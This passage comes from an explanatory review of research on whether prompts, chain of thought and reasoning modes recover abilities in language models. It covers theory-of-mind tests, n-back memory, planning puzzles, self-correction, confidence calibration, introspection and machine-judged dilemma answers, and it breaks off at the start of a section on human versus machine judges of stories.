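A short chain of thought helped models that weren't already reasoning. On HiToM, DeepSeek V3 rose from 66.5% to 72.3% and Qwen3-32B from 52.5% to 64.7%. Both models started lower here than they scored in the main comparison (69.4% and 58.6%), so the gains may be smaller than they look. They still fit the theory that written steps help with tasks that require a sequence of updates.

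Removing the 15 answer options also helped reasoning models. R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1%. Qwen3-8B's rose from 48.1% to 62.9% with thinking on, but fell from 55.7% to 51.0% with thinking off. Gong and colleagues suggest that reasoning models try to justify one of the options instead of working through the story. If so, the options would be a task demand for models that reason, even though they help a model that answers immediately. Considering 15 options could also lengthen the reasoning, so the output limit may have contributed here too.

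Gong and colleagues tried withholding the answer options until the model had finished reasoning. This improved scores on HiToM, where the answer is a container named in the story, but not on the other two tests. A question such as why one girl smiles at another has many reasonable answers, and without the options a model may settle on one that isn't listed.

### Newer models and real conversations

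Newer models already do so well on a classic false-belief test that prompting has little left to recover. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a test in which models estimated how likely a character was to look in each of several containers. At low, medium and high reasoning effort, GPT-5 assigned almost 100% to the place where the character believed the object was and 0% to its true location. GPT-4o's answers were much less consistent.

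GPT-5 was much better at inferring beliefs than at applying them. On SimpleToM, Gu and colleagues found that it scored 98.5% on mental states, 64.4% on behaviour and 40.0% on judgement. DeepSeek R1 did better on the last two, with 73.8% and 65.8%. Increasing o1's reasoning effort raised its behaviour score only from 58.8% to 60.2%. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and stronger models have since replaced it, so these scores don't show how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

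Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues (2026), in *PERSO*, tested some models from 2026 on real arguments from Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The model read the original post and one reply, then predicted what the poster would believe, feel and intend next. It also judged which of two replies had changed the poster's mind. Zamani and colleagues ran three sizes of Qwen3.5 with thinking off and on:

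| Question | 4B, off → on | 35B, off → on | 397B, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 66.0% → 63.5% | 71.8% → 69.8% | 80.5% → 79.0% |
| Emotion | 25.3% → 25.0% | 35.8% → 41.3% | 41.0% → 48.8% |
| Intention | 60.8% → 60.5% | 73.8% → 66.5% | 75.0% → 74.5% |
| More persuasive reply | 64.0% → 66.5% | 75.0% → 73.0% | 76.0% → 73.0% |

Thinking helped the two larger models predict emotions. Zamani and colleagues suggest that emotions depend on subtle cues, which careful reasoning can interpret, while beliefs are more explicit in the text. Belief scores fell in all three models, but by only 1.5 to 2.5 points. With 400 questions, a score of 75% has a standard error of about 2 points, so each of these drops could easily be due to chance. The 35B model's intention score fell further, by 7 points.

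These belief questions also differ from false-belief tests in asking how a person will respond to an argument rather than what someone failed to see. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the answer options from the poster's actual reply, and the human checkers agreed with each other least about emotions. A gain on the emotion questions may therefore partly reflect closer agreement with Gemini's interpretation of the reply. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest on all three kinds of prediction, with 83.0% on belief, 59.0% on emotion and 80.5% on intention.

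### Missing ability or unused ability

Saxena and colleagues consider two explanations for the gap between recognising a belief and using it. The models may lack some of the reasoning that connects a belief to an action, or they may have it and fail to use it in response to a plain question. Better prompts can fix only the second problem.

A higher score after a remedy doesn't prove that the model already had the ability. The examples from the same HiToM story probably supplied facts, and weight updates can teach a model something new. Even a reminder built from the model's own answer can raise the score by changing a bias. Saxena and colleagues accept that recovery under their remedies doesn't show what the original model had already learned.

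A remedy's failure doesn't prove that the ability is missing either. GPT-4o scored 42.2% on SimpleToM's judgement questions with the reminder and 39.2% with a general chain of thought, but 86.7% with the chain of thought about awareness. The first two results alone might have suggested that it couldn't judge actions by what people knew. A similarly effective prompt might exist for DynToM's questions about changing beliefs. The three models tested there were also small and had to choose an answer immediately.

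The evidence suggests that the larger models can predict behaviour but don't reliably do so unaided, since they predicted correctly when a prompt reminded them of their own correct answer about the character's belief. The evidence is weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, whose best behaviour score was only 20 points above guessing, and it doesn't establish what caused the DynToM failures. A stronger test would pair each SimpleToM story with a version in which the character knows the hidden fact, for example because Mary has already opened the can. If a reminder improved predictions in both versions, a bias towards predicting uninformed actions couldn't explain the gain.

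## Tests with exact checkers: working memory, planning and self-checking

Unlike a story about mouldy crisps, which has only a few possible answers, a puzzle can be made harder one step at a time and its solution checked exactly. One program can generate block-stacking problems with 5 blocks or 50 under the same rules, and another can check every move of the answer. Researchers can raise the difficulty gradually, with and without a particular prompt, and see where accuracy breaks down each time. A prompt that moves the breakdown from 10 steps to 40 has extended what the model can do. If accuracy breaks down at the same number of steps with or without the prompt, the prompt helped only on problems close to those the model could already solve.

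### Remembering letters

Working memory is the ability to hold a few pieces of information in mind while using them. Psychologists often measure it with the n-back task, in which people see letters one at a time and say whether each matches the letter n places earlier. In the 2-back version, a short sequence runs like this:

| Letter shown | Letter two places earlier | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
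| k | none | no match |
| t | none | no match |
| k | k | match |
| r | t | no match |
| t | k | no match |
| t | r | no match |

The final t is a *lure*. It repeats the letter one place back, so someone who remembers the letter but not its position will wrongly report a match.

Gong, Wan and Wang (2023), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 50 sequences of 24 letters at each of three levels. Only 8 letters in each sequence were matches, so a model that always answered "no match" would be right 67% of the time. They therefore relied on a measure of sensitivity from psychology:

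d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that catches 69% of the matches and wrongly reports a match for 31% of the other letters has a d′ of about 1, while guessing gives 0. GPT-3.5's d′ fell to about 1 at 3-back, where people's performance also typically drops. Gong and colleagues suggested that the model's architecture might impose a similar limit.

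Telling the model after each letter whether it had been right did not change the limit of about 3, and neither did asking it to think step by step. But the step-by-step prompt had the model explain each answer after giving it, so the explanation could help only with later letters. In a spatial version of the task, where an X moved around a grid, the same kind of step-by-step request did improve performance.

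A transformer can look back at every letter in its prompt, so a human-like storage limit would be surprising. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, suspected that weaker models had misunderstood the task. They had each model write the current letter, then the letter n places back, then its verdict. The replies showed which letter the model had retrieved, and these are the percentages of correct retrievals:

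| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | 51 | 43 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100 | 57 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100 | 99 | 93 |

Under 2-back instructions, Qwen did the 1-back task instead, retrieving the letter one place back almost every time. Gemma started with the 2-back task but drifted into 1-back about halfway through a sequence. It was more likely to continue with 1-back when Hu and Lewis planted 1-back answers in its earlier replies, so its own errors probably contributed to the drift.

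Clearer instructions had mixed effects. After practicing on four-letter sequences with every mistake corrected, Qwen still failed to give two correct answers in a row within ten attempts. The same practice lowered Llama's 3-back retrieval accuracy from 93% to 62%. Solved examples that progressed from 1-back to the tested level did help Llama. At 10-back, they raised its retrieval accuracy from 57% to 72%. Its verdicts improved from 72% correct, which is barely better than always answering "different", to 85%.

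Reciting the most recent letters before each verdict considerably improved retrieval, even in the weakest models. Hu and Lewis treat this as a different task because people would not have time to recite. That objection is fair for a study of human-like memory. The gain still counts as recovery through prompting, because the prompt supplied no letters that the model did not already have.

Misunderstanding does not explain all the failures. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested 15 older models with up to 14 billion parameters, which answered with a single character and without written reasoning. The prompt always showed the correct answers to earlier letters, so a model's own mistakes could not mislead it. In 76 of 90 cases, the answers fitted the requested rule better than any other rule, yet median sensitivity fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at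 4-back. At 2-back, the models reported a match for 79% of lures, letters that matched a position right next to the target, but for only 4% of other non-matches.

Gong then trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations. It identified a median of 95% of the lures that had fooled the models at 2-back. The activations therefore contained information about where the matching letter was, but the models' answers made little use of it. Partly erasing the identity of the competing letters inside the model raised sensitivity in 42 of 43 tests, and Qwen2.5-14B then did better at 3-back than it normally did at 2-back. No prompt can copy this edit, because the experimenter has to know which letter to spare. Reciting letters may have a similar effect by placing the right one next to the question, though nobody has tested that on these models.

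Written reasoning helps more clearly when models must track objects that change places. Dai and Fan, who found that reasoning left the median limit on counting unchanged, also had models follow four objects through a series of swaps. Turning thinking on increased the number of swaps that 12 of 13 models could follow, by a median factor of 4.6. At the number of swaps where direct answers failed, the models could still report the last swap and use an arrangement supplied in the prompt. They understood the task but could not keep track of the arrangement without writing it out, as the theory of serial computation predicts.

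### Block stacking with worked examples

Planning means finding a series of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. In 2024, the best models were poor at it even in a toy world of blocks. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, placed every block on a table and asked for a single stack in a stated order. The solution is to find the bottom block and add the others in turn. They showed the models solved examples and then tested stacks of 3 to 20 blocks. These are the percentages correct on 261 problems:

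| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| Examples of a method for any block problem | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Examples of stacking from the table | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought examples help only when they closely match the problem. The scores only partly support this. The general method, which takes every stack apart and rebuilds it, recovered most of GPT-4's gain and did better than the narrow examples with Claude 3 Opus. Their evidence about size is stronger, since accuracy fell steeply once the stacks grew taller than those in the examples, although the method stayed the same.

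Models did better on some simpler tasks. When GPT-4 Turbo had to say whether a coin was still heads up after a series of people flipped it or left it alone, adding "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy from 56% to 96%. With worked examples, accuracy stayed above 90% up to about 30 people. Examples that contained errors worked almost as well as correct ones, so the examples probably helped more by getting the model to write out steps than by teaching it a method. In arithmetic, GPT-4 Turbo solved every possible one-step problem, but its accuracy dropped as the expressions got longer, so getting single steps right did not guarantee that it could combine them.

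### The dispute over long solutions

Reasoning models could solve larger puzzles, but they too failed when the puzzles grew large enough. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested them on block stacking and three other puzzles. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a pile of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

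"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart V3. Thinking made no difference or slightly lowered accuracy on the smallest puzzles, and it helped on medium ones. On large puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to zero. As puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models wrote less reasoning, though most were far below their output limits. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not change the size at which accuracy collapsed.

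In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) blamed the experimental design. In one puzzle, pairs of people had to cross a river in a boat that held three. This puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs, but the checker still marked models wrong for not solving it, so the results for those versions are invalid.

Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi tests measured whether models would write out long lists. Some models had stopped partway and written that the pattern continued. But at about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the 12-disc solution, and most models' accuracy had collapsed before 9 discs. Lawsen acknowledges this gap and suggests that the models cut their answers short before reaching the limit. Later tests make output length a less likely explanation. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*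 (2025) allowed 30,000 tokens and found that no answer ran out of space. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the puzzle in stages, which kept each output short, and the model still had trouble at around eight discs.

Rare errors could produce much of the collapse. The solution for eight discs has 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. If each token has a 99.99% chance of being right, the whole list is right 77% of the time, but at 99.9% it is right only 8% of the time. Lawsen objects that such calculations assume models cannot adapt to their own limitations. The calculations still show that a sharp drop in complete solutions needn't mean the model has suddenly lost the method.

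When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs, several models wrote one with very high accuracy, though in few trials. This is weak evidence of planning, because the program is a textbook exercise and the computer generates all 32,767 moves. But supplying the method had not helped the models, and together the two results suggest that they knew what to do but could not carry it out reliably at length. Sprague and colleagues' experiments with arithmetic word problems had suggested the same.

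### Planning in newer models

The older verdict that language models cannot plan no longer holds. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new problems of eight kinds from an international planning competition, including block stacking with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and a program verified every plan. In a second version, random strings replaced all the meaningful names, so that "drive" or "truck" gave no hint of what an action did. These are the numbers of problems solved:

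| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a specialised planning program | 234 | 234 |

Gemini's reasoning showed that it often recognised familiar puzzles behind the random names, which may have helped it. But it never recognised four of the eight kinds of puzzle, and it lost only seven problems in total on those.

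The prompt included two solved examples from other kinds of problem and a list of common mistakes. GPT-3.5 solved nothing with this help, so the improvement came from the models, not the prompt. Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's jump to its training in reasoning. They did not test any model with its reasoning switched off, so their results don't show how much of this ability depends on written steps.

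Guo and colleagues paint a darker picture in *The Deterministic Horizon*. Their main puzzle asks for a series of swaps between neighbours that puts a row of 8 to 16 items in a given order. For all twelve models they tested, accuracy fell below 50% at somewhere between 19 and 31 moves. They describe GPT-4o's accuracy on puzzles that need d moves with a formula in which the risk of error grows at every move:

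accuracy ≈ exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²)

The formula crosses 50% at about 22 moves. It was fitted to GPT-4o's own results, so its close match to them doesn't confirm that weakening attention causes the errors.

Most remedies did little on puzzles that needed more than 20 moves. Telling the models the length of the shortest solution raised accuracy by 3.6 to 6.9 percentage points, and fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on ideal solutions raised it by 0.9 points. Giving the models a search program raised accuracy from 17–42% to 76–94%. That gain is useful in practice, but it isn't recovery, because the program solved the puzzle and the models only had to call it and pass on its answer.

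A horizon of 19 to 31 moves seems inconsistent with Corrêa and colleagues' tests, where several correct plans ran to more than 200 steps and one of GPT-5's had 1,729. Guo and colleagues used mostly older models and set the reasoning models to medium effort, which accounts for some of the difference. The kind of problem probably matters too. GPT-5's longest plan controlled a lift, where a planner can deliver passengers one after another and mostly ignore the earlier trips. In the swapping puzzle, every move changes the row that the next move starts from. Shojaee and colleagues had already found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about 4 in the river puzzle. The number of steps is therefore a poor way to compare difficulty between puzzles, though it is useful within a single puzzle.

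### Letters inside words

Character-level tasks show that thinking can help, hurt or do nothing, even within a single benchmark. *SyntaxBench*, published in October 2026, asks models to count letters, recognise palindromes and carry out other operations that a few lines of code could do. Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on palindromes depended on both the thinking mode and the number of solved examples in the prompt:

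| Solved examples | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| One | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| Four | 95.2% | 88.6% |

The paper's explanation, inconsistent formatting, is hard to believe here because every answer was readable and the errors all went one way. With four examples, the model recognised 91% of real palindromes without thinking and 77% with it, and rejected essentially every non-palindrome in both modes. Thinking seems to have made the model more likely to answer "no". Gemma4-31B scored about the same in both modes on the four easiest tasks. DeepSeek-R1-32B appeared to gain from thinking on several tasks, but its thinking can't be fully turned off, so its results are weak evidence.

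How accurately models count letters depends on how the software divides a word into tokens, as in the "strawberry" example. Without thinking or examples, models counted the letters of English words correctly 98% of the time when the word was a single token, but only 46% of the time when it had six or more. With thinking, the figures were 100% and 75%. The two sets of figures come from partly different models, so the gain from thinking is approximate. Random strings were easier than English words of the same length because the software divides them into tokens with fewer letters each.

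No model could reliably return the text between two numbered positions in a document of a few hundred words, and the best score was 6.75%. The benchmark covers only open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, so stronger models may do better.

### From puzzles to ordinary tasks

An exact checker can establish only that a model produced a valid solution of a certain length under fixed rules. Gemini often solved block problems by putting every block on the table and rebuilding from scratch, which the checker accepts no matter how many moves it wastes. Someone planning a house move would care about the waste, and would also have to notice unwritten requirements, as in the car-wash puzzle.

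A precise score also doesn't always measure a general ability. Dai and Fan found that one leading model could count up to 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). Across 16 models, though, differences between models explained about three quarters of the variation in the counting limit and the choice of symbols explained only 6%, so the differences between models were mostly real.

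Some evidence links these results to practical work. Among 24 models, those with higher counting limits tended to complete longer software tasks, as measured by the research group METR, with a correlation of 0.74 after controlling for general capability. Dai and Fan found this correlation by screening 66 benchmarks, and they hypothesize that the two measures share a common ability. Guo and colleagues report that models break down at 19 to 26 steps on tasks built from real software bugs, websites and databases, which suggests that the pattern extends beyond puzzles. Those tasks still have a single correct answer, so they offer little guidance on advice or writing, where a small error may not matter.

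### Reviewing an answer

A checker can also measure whether a model improves its own work. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 review their answers and try again with no outside information. GPT-3.5's score on a commonsense quiz fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. GPT-4's score on school arithmetic fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. The models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, possibly because asking a model to find problems with its answer suggests that the answer is wrong.

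GPT-3.5's quiz score rose to 89.7% when the researchers allowed it to revise only answers that were actually wrong. Random guessing could produce much of that gain. Each question had five options, so a model that was told it was wrong and picked one of the others at random would reach 82% after one try, and 88% after two if it never repeated an option.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, also 2024) separated the two kinds of review more thoroughly. GPT-4 often did worse when it criticised its own solutions to number puzzles, map-colouring problems and planning problems, but much better with a correct outside checker. Simply asking again until the checker accepted a solution kept most of the benefit, so the details of the feedback mattered little, and the checker was selecting among attempts,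 as in pass@k.

Feedback can't help a model that doesn't understand the task, as Qwen's ten corrected attempts at 2-back showed. But prompting can fix some failures to self-correct. In *Self-Correction Bench*, from 2025, Ken Tsui planted the same errors either in a user's message or in the model's own earlier text. The 14 models he tested often fixed an error in the message but missed it in their own text. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this difference. "Wait" hints that something may be wrong, but it doesn't identify the error or supply the correction, so the models must have been able to find and correct the error themselves.

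Reasoning models often write such prompts to themselves. Shojaee and colleagues checked every solution that Claude 3.7 Sonnet considered while it was thinking. On easy puzzles, it often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it started with wrong solutions and reached the right one later. On the hardest puzzles, it often settled on an early mistake and spent the rest of its reasoning on it. Self-correction therefore helped mainly on problems of intermediate difficulty. These traces show what the model wrote, but removing the checks and measuring the effect would give better evidence of what they contribute.

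### Asking for confidence

A model that can't correct a wrong answer might still recognise that it is doubtful. Its stated confidence is *calibrated* if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 20 points |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 points |

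Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives an average error of 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 12 points. A second model with the same 66 correct answers could state 66% every time and have an error of zero, but its confidence would not help anyone tell which answers to trust. A good test therefore also measures whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Reasoning seems to improve the calibration of models' stated confidence, with important exceptions. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025), Dongkeun Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Their calibration got worse when the researchers removed passages where a model explored alternatives or backtracked. Non-reasoning models became better calibrated when examples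 in the prompt encouraged them to reason this way. This improvement is a good candidate for recovery, since the weights did not change.

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, also from 2025, Zhiting Mei and colleagues found that reasoning models were often more than 85% confident in wrong answers, and that deeper reasoning made them more overconfident. Asking the models to examine their own reasoning improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two studies are compatible, because a reasoning model can be overconfident but less so than the model it replaced.

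### Introspection

A model's stated confidence may reflect how hard a question looks rather than self-knowledge, and another model could judge that difficulty equally well. Tests of introspection therefore check whether a model can report something about itself that an outside observer with the same information could not.

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned one model to predict its own answers to hypothetical questions, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, which suggests some privileged access, but only on simple tasks. Because the models were fine-tuned, the experiment can't show that prompting alone would have been enough.

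In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Siyuan Song and colleagues found no such access for language. They asked 21 open models to judge grammar and compared the judgements with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched a very similar model's. This is another reason not to treat a model's answer to a direct question as a report of what it has learned.

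In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the internal pattern for a concept into Claude models and asked whether they detected an injected thought. At the most favourable strength and layer, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported one when none had been injected. Such reports can therefore be informative, but a model's failure to mention something is poor evidence that it isn't there. In the n-back tests, for example, the position of the matching letter was readable inside models whose answers did not reflect it.

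## Problems without an answer key: dilemmas, case analysis and creative work

A program can check a plan for stacking blocks, but not advice about a troubled friendship. In 2000, the educational psychologist David Jonassen arranged most kinds of problem on a scale from well-structured to ill-structured. A well-structured problem, such as converting miles to kilometres, has a clear goal, a known method and a predictable result. An ill-structured problem has a vague or disputed goal, several defensible approaches and uncertain results. Jonassen's ill-structured types include case analysis (recommending a policy that affects several groups), design (planning a school curriculum) and dilemmas, where no answer satisfies everyone (deciding how to redistribute wealth). Choosing a college or finding out why a car won't start falls in between.

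Two good answers to a dilemma may recommend opposite things, so comparing them with an answer key would wrongly fail one of them. Each answer therefore needs a judge. Human judges are slow and expensive and often disagree, so many researchers instead use a language model and give it a reference answer for comparison. A new prompt can then raise the score either by improving the answer or by making it look more like the answers the judge scores highly.

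### Twenty-eight elements of reasoning

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, which they revised in November 2026, drew up a list of 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science:

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of any valid reasoning | 4 | Logical coherence; building complex ideas from simpler parts |
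| Control of one's own thinking | 5 | Self-awareness; managing goals; evaluating overall progress |
| Ways of organising knowledge | 7 | By sequence, by cause, by hierarchy |
| Operations on that knowledge | 12 | Selective attention; verifying a step; working forward from known facts |

The study covered 192,212 traces, or written records of reasoning. Most (169,552) came from 16 models solving 10,597 text problems, only 539 of which were ill-structured. The rest involved sound or images. The 18,000 image traces came from a curated dataset, and other models had polished parts of it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marked the passages in each trace that showed these elements and scored each element 0 if absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present.

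To compare models with people, Li and colleagues wrote 30 new problems and collected 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud as they solved them. In one problem, a close friend takes a day or two to answer texts but is attentive in person and active on social media. One participant blamed mismatched communication styles and added that slow replies hurt because quick ones made them feel connected. Olmo 3 7B, a small open model, gave the same explanation but broke the situation into parts, as an outside observer would. Every element except self-awareness and awareness of context appeared more often in the models' traces than in people's.

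### Less checking where nothing can be recomputed

The 30 problems included ten story problems, which are calculations set in a short narrative, and ten case analyses. These are the changes in score between the two kinds, adjusted for the length of the trace:

| Element | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying a step | −0.16 | −0.76 |
| Evaluating overall progress | −0.08 | −0.72 |
| Managing goals | +0.08 | −0.38 |
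| Self-awareness | +0.12 | −0.16 |

Models checked their work much less on the ill-structured problems than on the well-structured ones, while people checked theirs about as often on both. Li and colleagues suggest that models learned to check their work in training that rewarded verifiable answers, so they do it mainly where an answer can be recomputed. *R2-Write* (2026) similarly found that verifying answers and backtracking helped Qwen3 and DeepSeek models considerably in mathematics, but that both were largely missing when the models reasoned about open-ended writing.

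The contrast with people is less unfavorable to the models than it sounds, because the models started from a higher level. Over all 30 problems, models averaged 0.67 on verification and people 0.41. If the remaining ten problems scored about halfway between the other two kinds, models fell from roughly 1.05 on story problems to 0.29 on case analyses, and people from 0.49 to 0.33. Models may therefore check case analyses about as much as people do, but check calculations more. GPT-4.1 may also detect a repeated sum more easily than a second thought about a policy.

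Correct model traces scored 0.79 on verification and incorrect ones 0.21. This doesn't show that checking produced the right answers, since models check more on story problems and may also get more of those right. The models' traces were highly coherent whether they were correct or not, so a judge can't assume that a model's reasoning is sound because it is coherent. People's incorrect traces were much less coherent than their correct ones (1.02 against 1.81).

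### From successful traces to written guidance

Li and colleagues next asked whether models would do better if they followed the order of steps found in successful traces. They turned each trace into a graph with the marked passages as points. Links show whether one passage follows another, lies inside it or covers nearly the same text. They then combined the graphs for each type of problem and extracted a chain of seven elements, which they call a *reasoning topology*.

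The chain begins with whichever element is most strongly associated with success among those that open correct traces. From there it repeatedly follows the link most strongly associated with success to an element not yet in the chain. The measure of association is

NPMI = log[p(x, s) / (p(x) × p(s))] / −log p(x, s)

where p(x) is the share of traces containing the link, p(s) the share that succeed and p(x, s) the share that do both. Suppose half of all traces succeed, 20% contain a certain link, and 15% contain it and succeed. If the link had nothing to do with success, only 10% would do both. The NPMI is about 0.21, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means that the two always occur together.

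Li and colleagues show two types of problem in detail, calculation by a fixed procedure and diagnosis with treatment. In both, the successful chain of reasoning began with selective attention, or picking out what matters, but models more often began by working forward from the facts towards a solution.

To turn a chain into guidance, Li and colleagues gave it to Claude Sonnet 4.5 along with definitions of the problem types. Claude wrote one prompt for each type, ranging from 344 words for story problems to 1,215 for dilemmas. Suppose the dilemma is whether a country that is short of vaccine should protect all its own citizens before sending any doses abroad. The prompt has the model work in three phases:

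1. *Select what matters.* The model identifies the goals that conflict, such as a duty to citizens and saving the most lives. It lists the people affected, the firm limits, the uncertainties and anything irreversible. It sets aside vivid details that wouldn't change the choice, and conflicts that are only apparent, such as one over doses that would expire unused.
2. *Build the options.* The model combines these considerations without losing sight of any of them. It looks for further options, such as exporting doses once the most vulnerable citizens are safe. It settles the questions on which others depend, such as how many lives a dose would save in each place, and chooses a way to decide.
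3. *Examine and reconcile.* The model looks closely at the details that decide the matter and makes sure that its conclusion fits its principles and evidence.

The prompt supplies a method and identifies the type of problem, but it contains no facts about vaccines. The seven elements in the dilemma chain don't include verification, evaluation, goal management or self-awareness, the four elements that models had cut back when analyzing cases. The nearest thing to self-checking is the search for inconsistencies in the last phase. It is therefore hard to attribute any gain on dilemmas to restoring the checks that models leave out.

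### Results by model and type of problem

Li and colleagues tested the guidance on 15 open models, which they split into three groups of five by overall accuracy. These are the average changes in percentage points:

| Problems | Weakest five | Middle five | Strongest five |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | −3.6 | +1.0 | +5.3 |
| Well-structured | −2.7 | +4.7 | +5.9 |
| Ill-structured | +0.8 | +2.7 | +9.7 |
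| – Case analysis | +5.6 | +3.6 | +8.4 |
| – Design | −6.4 | −3.6 | +2.0 |
| – Dilemmas | +3.2 | +8.0 | +18.8 |
| Logic puzzles | −7.2 | −6.0 | −4.0 |

The five strongest models each gained between 10 and 34 points on dilemmas. Li and colleagues conclude that capable models have the elements of successful reasoning but don't use them without help. They suggest that weak models can't follow a long plan and solve the problem at the same time. The strongest group's drop on logic puzzles is within the margin of error, but the average drop of 5.7 points across all 15 models is not.

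Dilemmas account for most of the advantage on ill-structured problems, since the gain on design is small and uncertain even in the strongest group. Across all 15 models, guidance added 4.4 points on ill-structured problems. The paper's text reports a gain of 1.6 points on well-structured problems, but the results for the individual types average 2.6. Each figure has a standard error of more than a point, so the difference between the two kinds of problem could easily be due to chance.

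In *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools*, Ebouky, Bartezzaghi and Rigotti (2025) tested an earlier method that lets the model call on four separate prompts, such as one for recalling similar problems. They tested it only on mathematics, where it raised GPT-4.1's score on a set of 30 competition problems from 26.7% to 43.3%.

### Other explanations for the gain

The choice of test problems could have produced some of these changes by itself. For each model and type, Li and colleagues picked 50 problems, half of which the model had originally answered correctly and half incorrectly. A model with a 90% chance of getting any dilemma right would therefore start at 50%, but would get about 45 of the 50 right if it simply tried them all again. A model with a 20% chance would fall from 50% to about 20%. Strong models would appear to improve and weak ones to get worse, even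 without guidance.

The results partly fit this pattern. Without guidance, the strongest models had answered 78% to 95% of all the dilemmas correctly, and they gained most on dilemmas. Two very small models had answered about 17% correctly, and they lost 20 and 22 points. But the strongest models had also solved 66% to 76% of the logic puzzles without guidance, and their scores on those puzzles fell with it.

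The selection should also have produced an unguided score of 50%, but the strongest group started at 59.0%. Part of the difference arose because some models had too few failures to choose from. Qwen3-32B, for example, had failed only about 13 dilemmas. The rest suggests that either the models answered again without guidance or the judge regraded their answers. If the models answered again, the comparison already accounts for chance. Having each model answer a random set of dilemmas many times, with and without guidance, would separate the effect of guidance from chance.

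The grading is a more serious problem for dilemmas. GPT-4.1 was the only judge, and an answer passed if it was no worse than a reference answer by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also wrote the guidance. Answers that follow the guidance may resemble Claude's own, with the same lists of affected groups and trade-offs, and pass more often without offering better advice. GPT-4.1 had also decided which of the original traces counted as successful, so the guidance may partly describe the kind of answer GPT-4.1 tends to pass. Its standard for dilemmas doesn't look demanding, since Qwen3-32B's answers passed 94.5% of the time against those of what should be a much stronger model.

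People who don't know which answers came from guided models could judge whether the advice improved. Reference answers from human experts would remove the link with Claude. Researchers could test whether the order of the steps matters by comparing the guidance with a prompt of the same length that lists the same elements in a different order. If both worked equally well, the benefit would come from the general advice to consider everyone affected and look for more options. Without these controls, the 18.8 points show only that guidance produced answers GPT-4.1 rated more highly, not that it recovered an ability to handle dilemmas. The result also may not extend to personal dilemmas, since most of those tested began as biomedical or geopolitical claims.

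### When readers and machine judges disagree

A machine judge can agree well with people on one set of texts and badly on another. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared short stories by reasoning models with stories from the same prompts by models without reasoning training. Seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs without knowing which model had written which story. A group of machine judges scored the same stories for qualities such as empathy and authenticity. These are the shares of preferences that went to the reasoning model:

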